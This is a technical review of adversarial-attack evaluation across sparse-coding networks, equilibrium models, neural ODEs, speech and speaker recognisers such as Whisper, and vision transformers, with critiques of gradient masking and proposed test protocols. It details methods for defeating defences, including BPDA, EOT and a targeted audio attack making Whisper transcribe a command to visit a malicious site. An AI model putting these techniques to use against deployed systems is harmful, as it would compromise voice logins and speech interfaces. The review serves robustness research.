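### Reasons to expect robustness, and the first white-box attack

Paiton and colleagues argued that competition between neurons protects a network. An ordinary neuron's response stays the same when the input changes at right angles to its feature, whereas an LCA neuron's response usually drops because other neurons start to compete with it. To activate an LCA neuron, an attacker therefore has to make the input look more like its feature. They tested this on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using a targeted attack that had no limit on the size of its changes and stopped when the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label. In all but one comparison, the attack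 changed the images more on average when the network had an LCA layer.

That result is weaker than it looks because the attack did not search for the smallest change that works. A misleading gradient could also make the attack take a longer path. Paiton and colleagues expected a single LCA layer to help less with deeper classifiers and more complex images.

In *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022) extended a theorem on the stability of sparse codes to grouped neurons and other penalties. They tested only shallow networks, on a synthetic dataset and MNIST, with an iterative version of FGSM. Stability also depends on which features are active. If both neurons in the example above are active, a small input change along the difference between their features is amplified 2.2 times in the code. Without competition, it would be amplified at most 1.3 times.

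In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) gave the theory a harder test. Their networks compute a sparse code in the first layer and pass it directly to an ordinary convolutional network. According to Teti's conference slides, earlier defences used sparse coding to reconstruct the image before classifying it, and the attacks on those defences used little or no knowledge of the sparse-coding layer. The team describes its own attacks as the first to use full knowledge of such a layer.

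On UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions, a network with an LCA layer did well against a black-box attack but not against white-box PGD. Teti and colleagues concluded that sparse-coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", but found that the layer made adversarially trained networks more robust.

In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) had already tried hard to break a related design of their own. Their front end learns its dictionary by sparse coding but has no competition between neurons. It keeps the 15 strongest matches for each patch of a CIFAR-10 image, removes those that an attack within the budget could have produced, and replaces each remaining match with its sign, scaled by a fixed amount for that feature. They tried smooth replacements for the discontinuous steps, gradients averaged over nearby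 points, and up to 1,000 PGD steps. They also raised the budget until accuracy reached zero.

The network with the front end, which had no adversarial training, had 85.45% accuracy on clean inputs and 37.33% under attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network of the same type had 79.41% and 42.03%, respectively. The network with the front end did better against L2 changes of up to 0.6, with 60.47% accuracy compared with 52.09% for the adversarially trained network.

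These tests are unusually thorough for a new design, but the results had not levelled off. On a version that kept only the strongest match, raising the number of restarts from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy from 44.79% to 34.89%, and more restarts might have lowered it further. The label-only attack also probably missed many closer adversarial examples. It needed an average L2 change of 3.04, while the white-box attack succeeded on most pictures within the L∞ budget, where no change can exceed an L2 size of about 1.74.

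### LCANets++ on spoken commands

Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), three of whom were on the LCANets team, proposed using sparse coding at several depths in *LCANets++*. They tested the idea on recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop". Their plain network (CNN) has two convolutional layers. LCANet has an LCA layer in front, and LCANet++ replaces both convolutional layers with LCA layers separated by a normalisation layer. The LCA layers learn their features without labels.

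The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks with an L∞ budget.

| Attack | Network | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CNN | 86.6% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
| FGSM | LCANet | 93.9% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| FGSM | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| PGD | CNN | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| PGD | LCANet | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
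| PGD | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

The network with a single LCA layer was more vulnerable to PGD than the CNN, as had been found with images. With two LCA layers, accuracy at the largest budget rose from 0.5% to 56.7%. Dibbo and colleagues conclude that LCANet++ is more robust than the other two networks.

The LCANet++ results show two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. First, one-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did from ε = 0.016 upwards. At ε = 0.03, LCANet++ classified 41.4% of recordings correctly under FGSM and 56.7% under PGD, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 15.3% of recordings. (FGSM was also stronger than PGD against the CNN at 0.03, but by less than a percentage point.) Second, a larger perturbation budget strengthened PGD only slightly. Tripling it from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered LCANet++'s accuracy by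 2.1 percentage points, compared with 35.7 for the CNN.

The black-box attack seems at first to rule out a third sign, since it did far less damage than the white-box attacks. Dibbo and colleagues used a transfer attack from a substitute trained on the target's answers to their queries. At ε = 0.03 the attack was no more effective than Gaussian noise:

| Network | Gaussian noise | Transfer attack | White-box PGD |
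|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 86.3% | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| LCANet | 92.5% | 92.6% | 0.5% |
| LCANet++ | 92.7% | 92.8% | 56.7% |

The transfer attack also failed on the CNN, which has no defence and is extremely vulnerable at this budget, so the attack's failure on LCANet++ is not evidence of robustness. Dibbo and colleagues did not report an attack that queries the target directly to find adversarial examples, or one with an unlimited budget.

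These signs show that PGD was too weak, but they do not show why it was weak or how robust the network is. If the team used the same settings for all three networks, poor settings alone are unlikely to be the cause, because PGD worked well on the other two. The gradient may have deteriorated as it passed through the second LCA layer.

Another possibility is that many recordings had a gradient of exactly zero, so neither attack could change them. That would fit the nearly constant accuracy under both attacks at budgets from 0.016 upwards. Dibbo and colleagues set λ to 1 for these tests because they expected sparser codes to be more robust, but a higher λ also silences more neurons, which blocks more of the gradient. Still, some recordings might be robust at all of these budgets, which would also flatten the curves.

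### Three words and an unspecified attack

The experiments used three of the 35 classes in Google's Speech Commands dataset. An attacker therefore had two wrong labels to aim for instead of 34, and a network that separates three words well may not separate 35 as well. The standard AutoAttack also can't be run on three classes, because its targeted loss needs at least four.

The networks take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as input rather than the waveform itself. MFCCs summarise how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies in each short stretch of time. Dibbo and colleagues attacked the MFCCs directly. An attacker who can only play or upload a sound would have to find a waveform that produces the altered MFCCs, and there may not be one. But a slight change to the waveform might move some MFCCs by more than the attack's budget of 0.03. The paper does not give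 the scale of the MFCCs, so readers can't tell from the budget whether anyone could hear the difference.

The description of PGD leaves out the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. It also leaves out the number of LCA solver steps and how the attack computed gradients through the solver.

The comparison with the CNN has a further weakness. For the attack tests, the team trained every network for 20 passes through the data, and the CNN reached 86.6% clean accuracy. In a test with background noise, where training lasted 50 passes, the CNN reached 92.0%. At the highest noise level in that test, the LCA layers raised accuracy by 7.6 points on the small CNN but by only 0.6 points on a ResNet-18, a larger network. The table of white-box results does not include the ResNet-18.

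No adaptive retest of LCANets++ appears to have been published. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024), by the same first author, uses similar layers against a different threat, the reconstruction of private training data. Three of the four LCANets++ authors also worked on *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024), which points out that earlier tests of another kind of network with an internal solver had used inexact gradients, "raising concerns about gradient obfuscation".

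### Two gradients for one solver

An attacker can differentiate through a solver in two main ways. The first is to unroll it, treating each step as a layer and backpropagating through all of them. This gives the gradient of the calculation the network actually ran, but the gradient can vanish or explode over many steps. Unrolling is also an established way to train sparse-coding networks, and Tolooshams and Ba (2021) proved that it can learn the dictionary.

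The second way is to differentiate the equation that the final answer satisfies, ignoring the steps that led to it. When an LCA layer has settled, its active neurons satisfy Ga = b − λ, where G now has ones on its diagonal. A small change in the matches b therefore changes the active part of the code by G⁻¹ times that change. This implicit gradient takes little compute, but it is correct only if the solver has settled.

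If the solver in the two-feature example stops after five steps, the outputs are about 0.59 and 0.18. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes a₁ + 1.5a₂. Raising b₁ by 0.01 and running the five steps again raises this sum by about 0.002. The implicit formula gives a fall of about 0.006, so an attacker who relies on it will move the input in the wrong direction.

The same mistake can make a whole network look robust. A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until its output z stops changing, so that z = f(z, x). The implicit gradient of the output with respect to the input is

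∂z/∂x = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model on CIFAR-10 with implicit gradients and only eight solver steps. The solver did not get close to an equilibrium. Clean accuracy was 78.24%, and PGD with the implicit gradient raised it to 79.97% with ten steps and 80.10% with 1,000. Ten steps with an unrolled gradient lowered accuracy to 37.07%, and Square Attack lowered it to 5.95%.

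Running the solver for longer does not remove every problem. Yang and colleagues trained another model with 50 solver steps and tried a defence that classifies the picture from an intermediate state. PGD with the implicit gradient at the final state left 75.25% accuracy, but the defence did not use that state. When they estimated the gradient at intermediate states instead, accuracy fell to 12.44%.

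Yang and colleagues' best equilibrium models were about as robust as ordinary networks of similar size. They report 54.09% accuracy under AutoAttack for their largest model and 52.19% for an ordinary network, and describe the equilibrium model as slightly more robust. But ten-step PGD lowered the equilibrium model's accuracy to 51.70%, so its advantage disappears when we use the result from the stronger attack.

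### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE layer treats its input as the starting point of a differential equation and returns the solution at a later time. A solver approximates the solution in steps, using either a fixed step size or one it adjusts to keep the estimated error below a tolerance.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed an ODE layer and proved that it is stable, meaning a sufficiently small change to its input causes only a small change to its output. They put it at the start of a small ResNet and trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy was 91.57% on clean pictures and 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. A similar ResNet without the layer, trained with the TRADES version of adversarial training, had an accuracy of 45.24% under attack.

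Their further tests undermined the result. An attack with the margin loss reduced the new network's accuracy to 0%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack reduced it to 11.68%. The TRADES network kept 39.77% accuracy under the first attack and 65.97% under the second. The stability proof did not prevent these failures, because it does not show that a change of 0.031 is small enough for the proof to apply or that the layers after the ODE are stable.

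Huang and colleagues traced the false robustness to the solver. They trained larger networks with the same layer and different solvers:

| Solver | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Dormand–Prince, adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Dormand–Prince, adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |

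With an adaptive solver, changing the picture also changes the step sizes, which the team believes disturbs the gradient. The pattern supports this explanation, but each row is a separately trained network. A more direct test would take the weights trained with the adaptive solver, compute gradients with fixed steps, and test the resulting pictures on the original network. The loss function may also have contributed, since PGD used cross-entropy while the two successful attacks used the margin between the logits.

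A later design, SODEF, put a neural ODE behind the feature layers of an adversarially trained classifier. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang and co-workers (2021) reported large gains over other neural ODEs. They also reported that SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on the complete network and also tested the network on examples that AutoAttack had generated against the original classifier.

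Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found two flaws in the transfer test. First, AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails to fool the source network. The original classifier was fairly robust, so most of the transferred "adversarial examples" were clean images. Second, AutoAttack stops as soon as the source network errs, often before the change is large enough to fool a second network. The team instead ran APGD for 100 steps on every image to raise the loss as far as possible. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack examples and 52.2% on the APGD ones. The original classifier had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the ODE layer had added no robustness.

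SODEF was one of nine defences in the study that adapt their calculations to each input, and the team found that none was much more robust than a good fixed network. Another of the nine corrects the outputs of every layer by solving an optimisation problem. Its accuracy at 2/255 fell from a reported 34.5% to 5.6% under APGD with BPDA. Croce, Gowal and colleagues warn that BPDA with the identity function can become weaker when a solver runs for many steps, since the solver's output may differ a lot from its input. A failed BPDA attack is therefore poor evidence that such a layer is robust.

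### A test for LCANets++

These cases suggest how to find out whether LCANet++ is robust. A tester would keep its weights and solver fixed and attack it as follows:

1. Check that both LCA layers have settled, and count the recordings whose gradient is exactly zero.
2. Run PGD and APGD with the margin loss and gradients from the unrolled solver, in 64-bit arithmetic.
3. Repeat the attacks with implicit gradients if the layers have settled. If the two gradients disagree, compare both with the change in the loss when the MFCCs move slightly.
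4. Use BPDA with a smooth curve in place of the threshold, so that silent neurons still pass some gradient. A small network trained to imitate each LCA layer could serve as a second stand-in.
5. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and raise ε until it reaches zero.
6. Run Square Attack, adapted to MFCCs, and an attack that uses only the predicted word.
7. Transfer APGD examples from the CNN and from LCANet, without stopping at the first error.

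FGSM has already lowered the upper bound on accuracy under attack at ε = 0.03 to 41.4%. If the new attacks together bring it close to LCANet's 0.5%, the second LCA layer was masking the gradient. If it stays near 40%, the claim becomes much stronger, and the next comparison should be with an adversarially trained CNN, which the original experiments lack. The networks have only two convolutional or LCA layers, so the tests should take little compute, even on all 35 words.

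## Speech and speaker recognition: carrying the tests over to audio

Dibbo and colleagues attacked the MFCCs directly when they tested LCANets++. An attack on the waveform needs a different kind of perturbation budget and, for systems that transcribe speech, a different measure of error.

### From waveform to prediction

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one moment on a scale from −1 to 1. Speech systems usually take 16,000 samples per second, so five seconds of speech contains 80,000 input numbers, 26 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Many systems convert the samples into features before the neural network starts work:

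1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds.
2. Compute how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy in a few dozen frequency bands and take the logarithm of each sum.
4. For MFCCs, combine the logarithms into a smaller set of coefficients.

Speaker recognisers often add each feature's rate of change, normalise the features and drop frames without speech. The network then picks a label. In a transcription system, it scores possible letters or word pieces, and a search procedure assembles them into a sentence.

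Most of these steps have a usable gradient, but an attacker can lose it in several places. Dropping silent frames and choosing word pieces in the search are discrete decisions, so gradients don't pass through them. Attackers usually avoid the search by computing the loss directly from the network's scores. The logarithm is very steep near silence, and many programs replace tiny energies with a fixed minimum, which makes the gradient zero there. If a separate program computes the features, automatic differentiation stops at them even though the formulas are differentiable, and testers may be tempted to attack the features alone.

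A fixed budget on the features does not correspond to a fixed budget on the waveform. Suppose an attacker adds 0.0001 to the amplitude of a frequency band. If the amplitude was 0.0001, the band's energy quadruples and the natural logarithm of the energy rises by 1.39. If the amplitude was 0.1, the logarithm rises by only 0.002. The same change in sound uses about 700 times as much of the feature budget in the quiet band as in the loud one.

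Some altered features have no matching waveform. Neighbouring frames share many samples, so an attacker can't change the features of one frame without affecting the next.

### Decibels and hearing

Audio researchers usually describe the size of a change by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(RMS of the speech / RMS of the change).

RMS, or root mean square, is the square root of the average squared sample. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1 and the attacker changes every sample by 0.002, the ratio of speech amplitude to change amplitude is 50 and the SNR is 34 dB. Each 20 dB increase in SNR means the change is ten times smaller in amplitude relative to the speech.

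The same L∞ budget gives a lower SNR on a quieter recording. With an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the SNR in the example drops to 28 dB. Published budgets are therefore hard to compare. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, report an average of about 31 dB for PGD with a budget of 0.002. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, report about 49 dB for a budget of 0.0015. The smaller budget accounts for only 2.5 dB of the difference. Both teams used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but they may have scaled them differently, or one attack may have left more samples well below the limit.

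SNR is also a poor guide to what people hear. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one millisecond turns every peak into a trough, so the difference between the two versions has twice the tone's amplitude. The SNR is −6 dB, yet the tone sounds the same. Because SNR averages over the whole recording, a hiss during a pause lowers it as much as an equally strong hiss under loud speech, where a listener might not notice it.

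A limit based on hearing accounts for this effect, called masking. The attacker estimates how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before a listener notices it, and tries to keep the change below that level. PGD can't enforce this limit by clipping each sample separately, so attackers often add a penalty to the loss instead.

Other researchers measure sound quality after the attack. PESQ, a program that models human hearing, compares two recordings and returns a score between −0.5 and 4.5, with higher scores for smaller audible differences. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one L2 attack had an SNR of 53 dB and a PESQ score of 4.24, while FGSM had 29 dB and 2.23. Another attack's SNR was 20 dB lower than FGSM's, but its PESQ score was only 0.36 lower. They caution that nobody knows how closely either measure matches human perception.

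### Twenty-two defences for speaker recognition

A speaker recogniser decides whose voice is on a recording. If it chooses from a fixed list of people, accuracy under attack means the same as it does for pictures. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported that a black-box attack called FAKEBOB defeated four defences borrowed from speech recognition. The 2022 benchmark, by some of the same researchers, was a much broader test.

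It covered 22 ways of transforming a recording before or during feature extraction. Four act on the samples by rounding them, adding random noise or smoothing them in one of two ways. Three remove some frequencies, and seven compress the recording with formats such as MP3. The other eight are versions of the team's own method, feature compression (FeCo), which groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average.

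The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD, PGD with the margin loss, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Two of the three black-box attacks search by querying the recogniser. The third, Kenansville, breaks the recording into components and rebuilds it without some of them.

The team first tested each defence with transfer attacks, using adversarial recordings made for an undefended recogniser. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 recordings of ten speakers, with an L∞ budget of 0.002.

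| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.2% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| Opus compression | 88.6% | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| FeCo, best version | 94.0% | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
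| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks with more steps often did worse against the defences, probably because the extra steps fitted the changes more closely to the undefended recogniser. The advice to add steps until accuracy stops falling therefore applies only when the attack is optimised against the defended recogniser.

Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the defences. They used BPDA against rounding and compression, with the identity function as the stand-in, and EOT against the random defences. Most of the defences became ineffective, including all five that other researchers had proposed for speaker recognition. Random noise, the best defence in the first test, failed against EOT.

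BPDA did not improve the attacks on constant-bit-rate compression, and the team concluded that these formats resist BPDA. That doesn't mean the formats protect the recogniser, because the transfer attack in the first test had already reduced accuracy to 14.1% with Opus and to almost nothing with AAC and MP3.

BPDA probably failed because the identity function was a poor stand-in for the compression. Chen and colleagues found that compression at a constant bit rate changed the waveform much more than rounding or a variable bit rate did, and that the output was not aligned in time with the input. If a format delays 16 kHz audio by one millisecond, the gradient at each output sample should go to the input sample 16 places earlier, but the identity function assigns it to the input sample at the same position. They suggest aligning the two recordings first or finding a more accurate stand-in,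 but tested neither.

### Feature compression and adversarial training

For the final tests, the team used AudioNet, a convolutional network that distinguishes 251 speakers, and adversarially trained it with some of the defences built in. The table gives accuracy on 2,887 recordings. The attacks used BPDA against rounding and averaged 50 gradients per step against the two random defences.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps |
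|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% |
| Adversarial training and rounding | 95.74% | 64.08% |
| Adversarial training and random noise | 95.57% | 59.22% |
| Adversarial training and median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% |
| Adversarial training and FeCo | 97.81% | 85.50% |

FeCo appeared to add almost 32 points. With a cluster ratio of 0.2, it sorts 500 frames into 100 groups and passes on the average of each. The grouping algorithm, k-means, starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording can produce different groups from run to run.

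Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack against their own best defence, a step many designers skip. On 1,000 of the recordings, they increased the number of gradients averaged per step to 275 and reduced the step size from a fifth to a twentieth of the budget. Accuracy fell to 60.62%. A tuned attack on the network with adversarial training alone reduced accuracy to 47.0%, so FeCo's advantage shrank to 13.62 points. The attack on FeCo also needed 27,500 gradient computations per recording instead of 100.

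The remaining advantage is too large to be sampling error, but 60.62% is an upper bound. The team varied the number of steps only at the original step size, and varied the step size only with 100 steps. At the smallest step size they tried, a hundredth of the budget, 100 steps could not move a sample from one end of its allowed range to the other. A longer attack with small steps might therefore have done better.

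FeCo could also be masking part of the gradient. The team classes it as differentiable, but backpropagation through the averages treats the groups as fixed. If a small change moves a frame into another group, both groups' averages jump, and the gradient does not reflect this. Averaging over random starting points helps with the randomness but does not account for these jumps. Comparing the loss at nearby points, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-winners-take-all, would be a useful further test.

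The team also built an attack specifically for FeCo, creating features that FeCo should compress into ones known to fool the undefended network. EOT worked better because this attack could not control the order of the groups. Turning the altered features back into sound added noise and made the strongest attacks less effective. Results on features can therefore overstate what an attacker can do with a real recording.

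All these attacks were untargeted, but an attacker trying to get past a voice login has to imitate a particular customer and score above the system's acceptance threshold. The benchmark's accuracy figures do not show how often such an attack would succeed.

### Counting errors in a transcript

Transcription has no fixed list of labels, and a transcript can be partly right. Researchers therefore use the word error rate (WER):

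WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / number of words in the correct transcript.

If the correct transcript is "turn the lights off" and the system writes "turn lights off right now", one word is missing and two are extra, so the WER is 3/4, or 75%. The WER can exceed 100% when the system writes many extra words.

A failed attack leaves a low word error rate (WER), so the measured WER is a lower bound on what the best possible attack could cause. An average WER also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A WER of 50% could mean that half the words are wrong in every transcript, or that half the transcripts are entirely wrong and the rest are correct.

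An untargeted attack succeeds if it damages the transcript in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker must make the system output a chosen sentence, usually word for word. This is much harder than a targeted attack on an image classifier, where the attacker has to force only one label.

### Whisper: robust to noise, vulnerable to attack

Whisper is a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI trained on up to 681,000 hours of recordings. It copes unusually well with background noise. Olivier and Raj compared its robustness to noise and to adversarial attack, and included a SpeechBrain model trained only on LibriSpeech. They attacked the models with 200 steps of PGD under an L2 budget. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the SpeechBrain model and four multilingual Whisper models.

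| Model | No change | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the speech. At 40 dB, the PGD perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, yet it did slightly more damage to every Whisper model than the noise did. Whisper small is similar in size to the SpeechBrain model, and its error in noise was 37 points lower, but under attack this advantage almost disappeared. Training on varied recordings had made it more robust to noise without making it much harder to attack.

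In their targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make the models transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The attack minimises the loss for that sentence plus a penalty on the size of the change to the audio. Each time this succeeds, the attack lowers the limit on the change to each sample by 30% and continues, up to eight times. The first word piece was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. Attacking one recording took about 25 minutes on Whisper medium, compared with two minutes for the untargeted attack.

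The attack worked on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the Whisper model. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may give some protection, but they tested only 17 recordings, so three more successes would have raised Whisper large from 82% to 100%. They say they counted only successes with an SNR above 30 dB, yet they report an average SNR of 29.5 dB for Whisper medium and 26.6 dB for Whisper large. Either some of the successes on these two models were below 30 dB, or the averages include recordings that were not counted as successes.

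The multilingual models can also be attacked through language detection, which they run before transcribing. In a separate test, 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB were enough to make Whisper medium choose the wrong language, and the WER for Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. Olivier and Raj also trained a single perturbation on 70 recordings, which an attacker could prepare in advance and add to new ones. At about 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested.

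As a defence, they added random noise to the input of Whisper base. This cut the WER under PGD at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised it on clean recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%. They do not mention using EOT, which defeated random-noise defences in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, so the 35.6% needs to be retested with EOT.

### Newer models and defences

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison between noise and attack to many more speech recognisers. It has 114 test scenarios, including accents, echoes, background noise and special effects. Two kinds of white-box attack add changes at 10 to 40 dB. One runs PGD on each recording separately, and the other looks for a single change that works on many recordings.

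The table shows the rise in WER above its clean level, in percentage points, averaged over the English test sets and budgets. For ordinary disturbances, the team also adjusted the rise for how badly each one degraded the sound, so that column is not directly comparable with the attack columns.

| Model | Clean WER | Ordinary disturbances, adjusted | PGD on each recording | One change for many recordings |
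|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Wav2Vec 2.0 large did worst under ordinary disturbances but best under PGD. It may have scored well because PGD worked less well on it, rather than because it is more robust. The universal attack, which applies the same change to many recordings, did more damage to Wav2Vec than to any other model in the table.

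Shah and colleagues also report that models trained with the CTC loss, which lets a network label each frame separately, resisted attacks best overall. Parakeet CTC is an exception, with the largest rise in the table under PGD. The averages also combine changes at 40 dB with changes at 10 dB, which have almost a third of the speech's amplitude and are easy to hear.

Some recent work on defences still relies on attacks that ignore the defence. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) suggests that low-pass filters offer some protection against attacks that make Whisper write nothing. In the speaker-recognition benchmark, accuracy with a low-pass filter was 0% even against attacks that ignored the filter. The tasks differ, so this result does not refute the suggestion, but it is a good reason to test Whisper with attacks that account for the filter.

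*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested noise reduction and other processing against attacks on language models that accept audio. With noise reduction at full strength, the attack worked 70% of the time when the attacker supplied the original file and never when a phone had recorded the sound. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the processing could adapt. When the search for attack sounds accounted for shifts of the recording, the sounds still worked after such shifts.

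Audio researchers have shared test suites, but these do less than RobustBench does for images. The Hugging Face Open ASR Leaderboard ranks speech recognisers on natural recordings, without an attacker. Speech Robust Bench supplies code and test recordings, but its users must compute the attacks afresh for each model. SpeakerGuard, the platform that Chen and colleagues released with their benchmark, includes attacks and defences for speaker recognition, but its web page lists no news after 2022 and no ranking of submitted models. It is unclear whether any other project maintains an audio counterpart to RobustBench.

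### Adapting the image tests

The main rule from image testing, to attack the whole defended system, also applies to audio. The tester includes feature extraction in the attack and computes gradients back to the waveform samples. BPDA and EOT work as they do for images, but BPDA's stand-in for a compression format may have to correct for delays.

The tester should save each altered recording as an ordinary sound file, reload it, and check both the budget and the prediction. Chen and colleagues saved theirs at 16 bits per sample for this reason. Rounding to 16 bits matters little at a budget of 0.002, which is about 66 steps on that scale. But if speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, a change at 49 dB averages only about six steps, and rounding could undo part of it.

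AutoAttack takes more work to adapt to audio. Its gradient attacks can be used on a speaker recogniser with at least four speakers once the tester changes the valid input range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. Square Attack would have to alter short stretches of sound instead of image patches. For transcription, the margin loss must compare scores at each position in the sentence, and there are too many possible wrong sentences to target each one.

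Combining the results of several attacks also works differently, because a transcript can be partly right. The tester can take the highest number of word errors that any attack caused on each recording, add these up and divide by the total number of words in the correct transcripts. Targeted attacks need a separate success rate, because an attack can cause many word errors without making the system output the attacker's sentence.

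Accuracy is still a suitable measure for LCANets++ because the networks choose between three words. The tester would run PGD on the waveform, recompute the MFCCs at every step and report accuracy at several SNRs. If a differentiable version of the MFCC program gives the same features as the original, the existing networks need no retraining.

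## Vision transformers and convolutional networks: separating the architecture from its training

A sound attack can show that one network is more robust than another, but not why. The two may differ in architecture, size, training images, training method and how much their designers tuned them. Researchers faced this problem when they asked whether vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks.

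The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it then updates every patch with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights that depend on their contents. Nobody designed either architecture as a defence, and gradients normally pass through both without trouble.

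### The first comparisons

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on publicly available ImageNet models that had no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, the small vision transformer ViT-S/16 had 48.1% accuracy and the convolutional ResNet-50 had 13.2%. With 1,000 test images, the 95% intervals are about ±3 and ±2 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

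But the transformer had 49 million parameters against 25 million, and it had trained on 14 million other pictures before ImageNet. Some of the team's other results show how much training matters:

| Model | Type | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | Transformer | 63.4% | 59.8% |
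| DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| Swin-S/4 | Transformer with local attention | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolutional | 28.2% | 13.2% |

DeiT-B/16 and the two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same architecture. Training alone moved their accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.4% to 59.8%, a wider range than the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet. (Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.)

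The models' ranking also depended on the attack. Swin-S/4 beat the ResNet by 12 points under PGD but lost to it by 5 under AutoAttack. The same attack may come closer to the best possible attack on one model than on another.

Shao and colleagues also certified the models by randomised smoothing, with a denoiser in front of each model. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for a ResNet-50. These results don't depend on the strength of an attack, but the models still differed in size and training.

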